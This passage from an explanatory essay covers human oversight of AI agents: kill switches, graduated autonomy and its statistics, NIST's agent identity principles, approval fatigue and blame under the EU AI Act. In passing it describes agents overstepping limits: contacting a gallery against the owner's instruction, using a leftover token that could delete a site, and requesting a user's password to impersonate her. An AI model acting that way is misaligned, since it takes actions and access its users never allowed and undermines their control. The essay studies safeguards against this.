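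The potter's agent could reach all of these in a week. It might propose closing her account with her main clay supplier or buying a domain. It might also order 400 rolls of bubble wrap when she normally buys ten, or draft an email to a gallery after she told it never to contact galleries without her. The bubble wrap order could be cheap, refundable and within her budget, so limits on cost and irreversibility would let it through. The agent can recognise an unusual order only if it has a record of normal ones, and in a new shop it has none.

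IMDA also applied its framework to OpenClaw, the agent software that many Moltbook users ran, and recommended that a kill switch run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems.

The Singapore Consensus came out in July 2026, after a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its text describes it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", so no company has to follow it. In the companion report, Bengio and colleagues write that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. At 15 seconds each, 2,000 approvals would take a person more than eight hours, and the measurements from Claude Code suggest that the person would be paying little attention by then.

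Bengio and colleagues propose that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. An organisation can combine approvals with live monitoring, batch reviews of actions, and AI that helps people supervise. They cite the example of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

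They also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals once it has shown that it is reliable. This is sensible, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent has made no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate still consistent with that record at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 correct refunds, the agent could still be making mistakes in about 3% of cases. At 1,000 refunds a month, that would be about 30 mistakes. A shop might accept this for five-dollar refunds, but a company would need a far longer record before letting an agent delete databases, and it may never collect one because such deletions are rare.

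The record also has to show whether the agent's work was correct. If a manager approved 100 refunds without reading them, the approvals aren't evidence that the refunds were correct. A new model or a new kind of task can also make the old record irrelevant. The guidance tells developers to use performance data but doesn't specify how much they need, or when they should withdraw autonomy they granted because of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance frameworks and regulation haven't yet caught up with agents that gain autonomy through their performance.

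### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST is working on how to identify agents and decide what they may access. Its February concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to warn against relying too heavily on human approval. It compares the danger to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends login requests to their phone until they accept one to make the requests stop. An agent that keeps asking for access can get its user into the same habit. The approvals then also stop being evidence that the user meant to authorise anything.

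The post also describes the risk that an agent could ask a user for her password and use it to impersonate her. The agent could ask through a feature of the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools. The feature lets an agent request more information from the user partway through a task, and the protocol warns developers not to use it for sensitive information.

NIST points to "flight plans", sets of agent actions that the user approves together, as a way to reduce the number of requests. These could save a lot of time, but only software can make an agent keep to its plan. If the potter approves "publish the site and email the receipt" but her agent still has a token that can delete the site, her approval doesn't prevent the agent from deleting it.

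Booth (2026) set out ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

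These principles would have helped PocketOS more than a permission prompt, because they would have denied the agent the old token it found. They don't define which stakes are high enough to involve a person. NIST says current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples.

### Blame without control

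If the agent rejects 66 applicants by mistake, the company can blame the personnel manager who was assigned to oversee it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is checking it.

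Article 14's treatment of over-reliance gives this criticism some support. The article requires providers to help overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but a manager who sees a warning every morning can still be too rushed to resist it if her company gives her 600 applications to check by noon. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address over-reliance caused by design and context. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

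Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't make the manager liable, because its duties and fines fall on the provider and the deployer. The lack of a working stop control is evidence against the provider, and her lack of training or authority to use it is evidence against her employer. Removing her would leave the applicants with nobody to notice the mistake, and the company could blame the software.

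This reply is right about the law, but the manager's employer can still discipline her. The reply also depends on someone checking whether she could have done the job. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

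An employer could apply the same test to the manager's job by slipping 20 plainly wrong rejections into a day's batch, holding back all the emails and counting how many of the 20 she catches. If she catches three, the employer knows before any applicant is harmed that her oversight isn't working and that it has to change her workload or the system.
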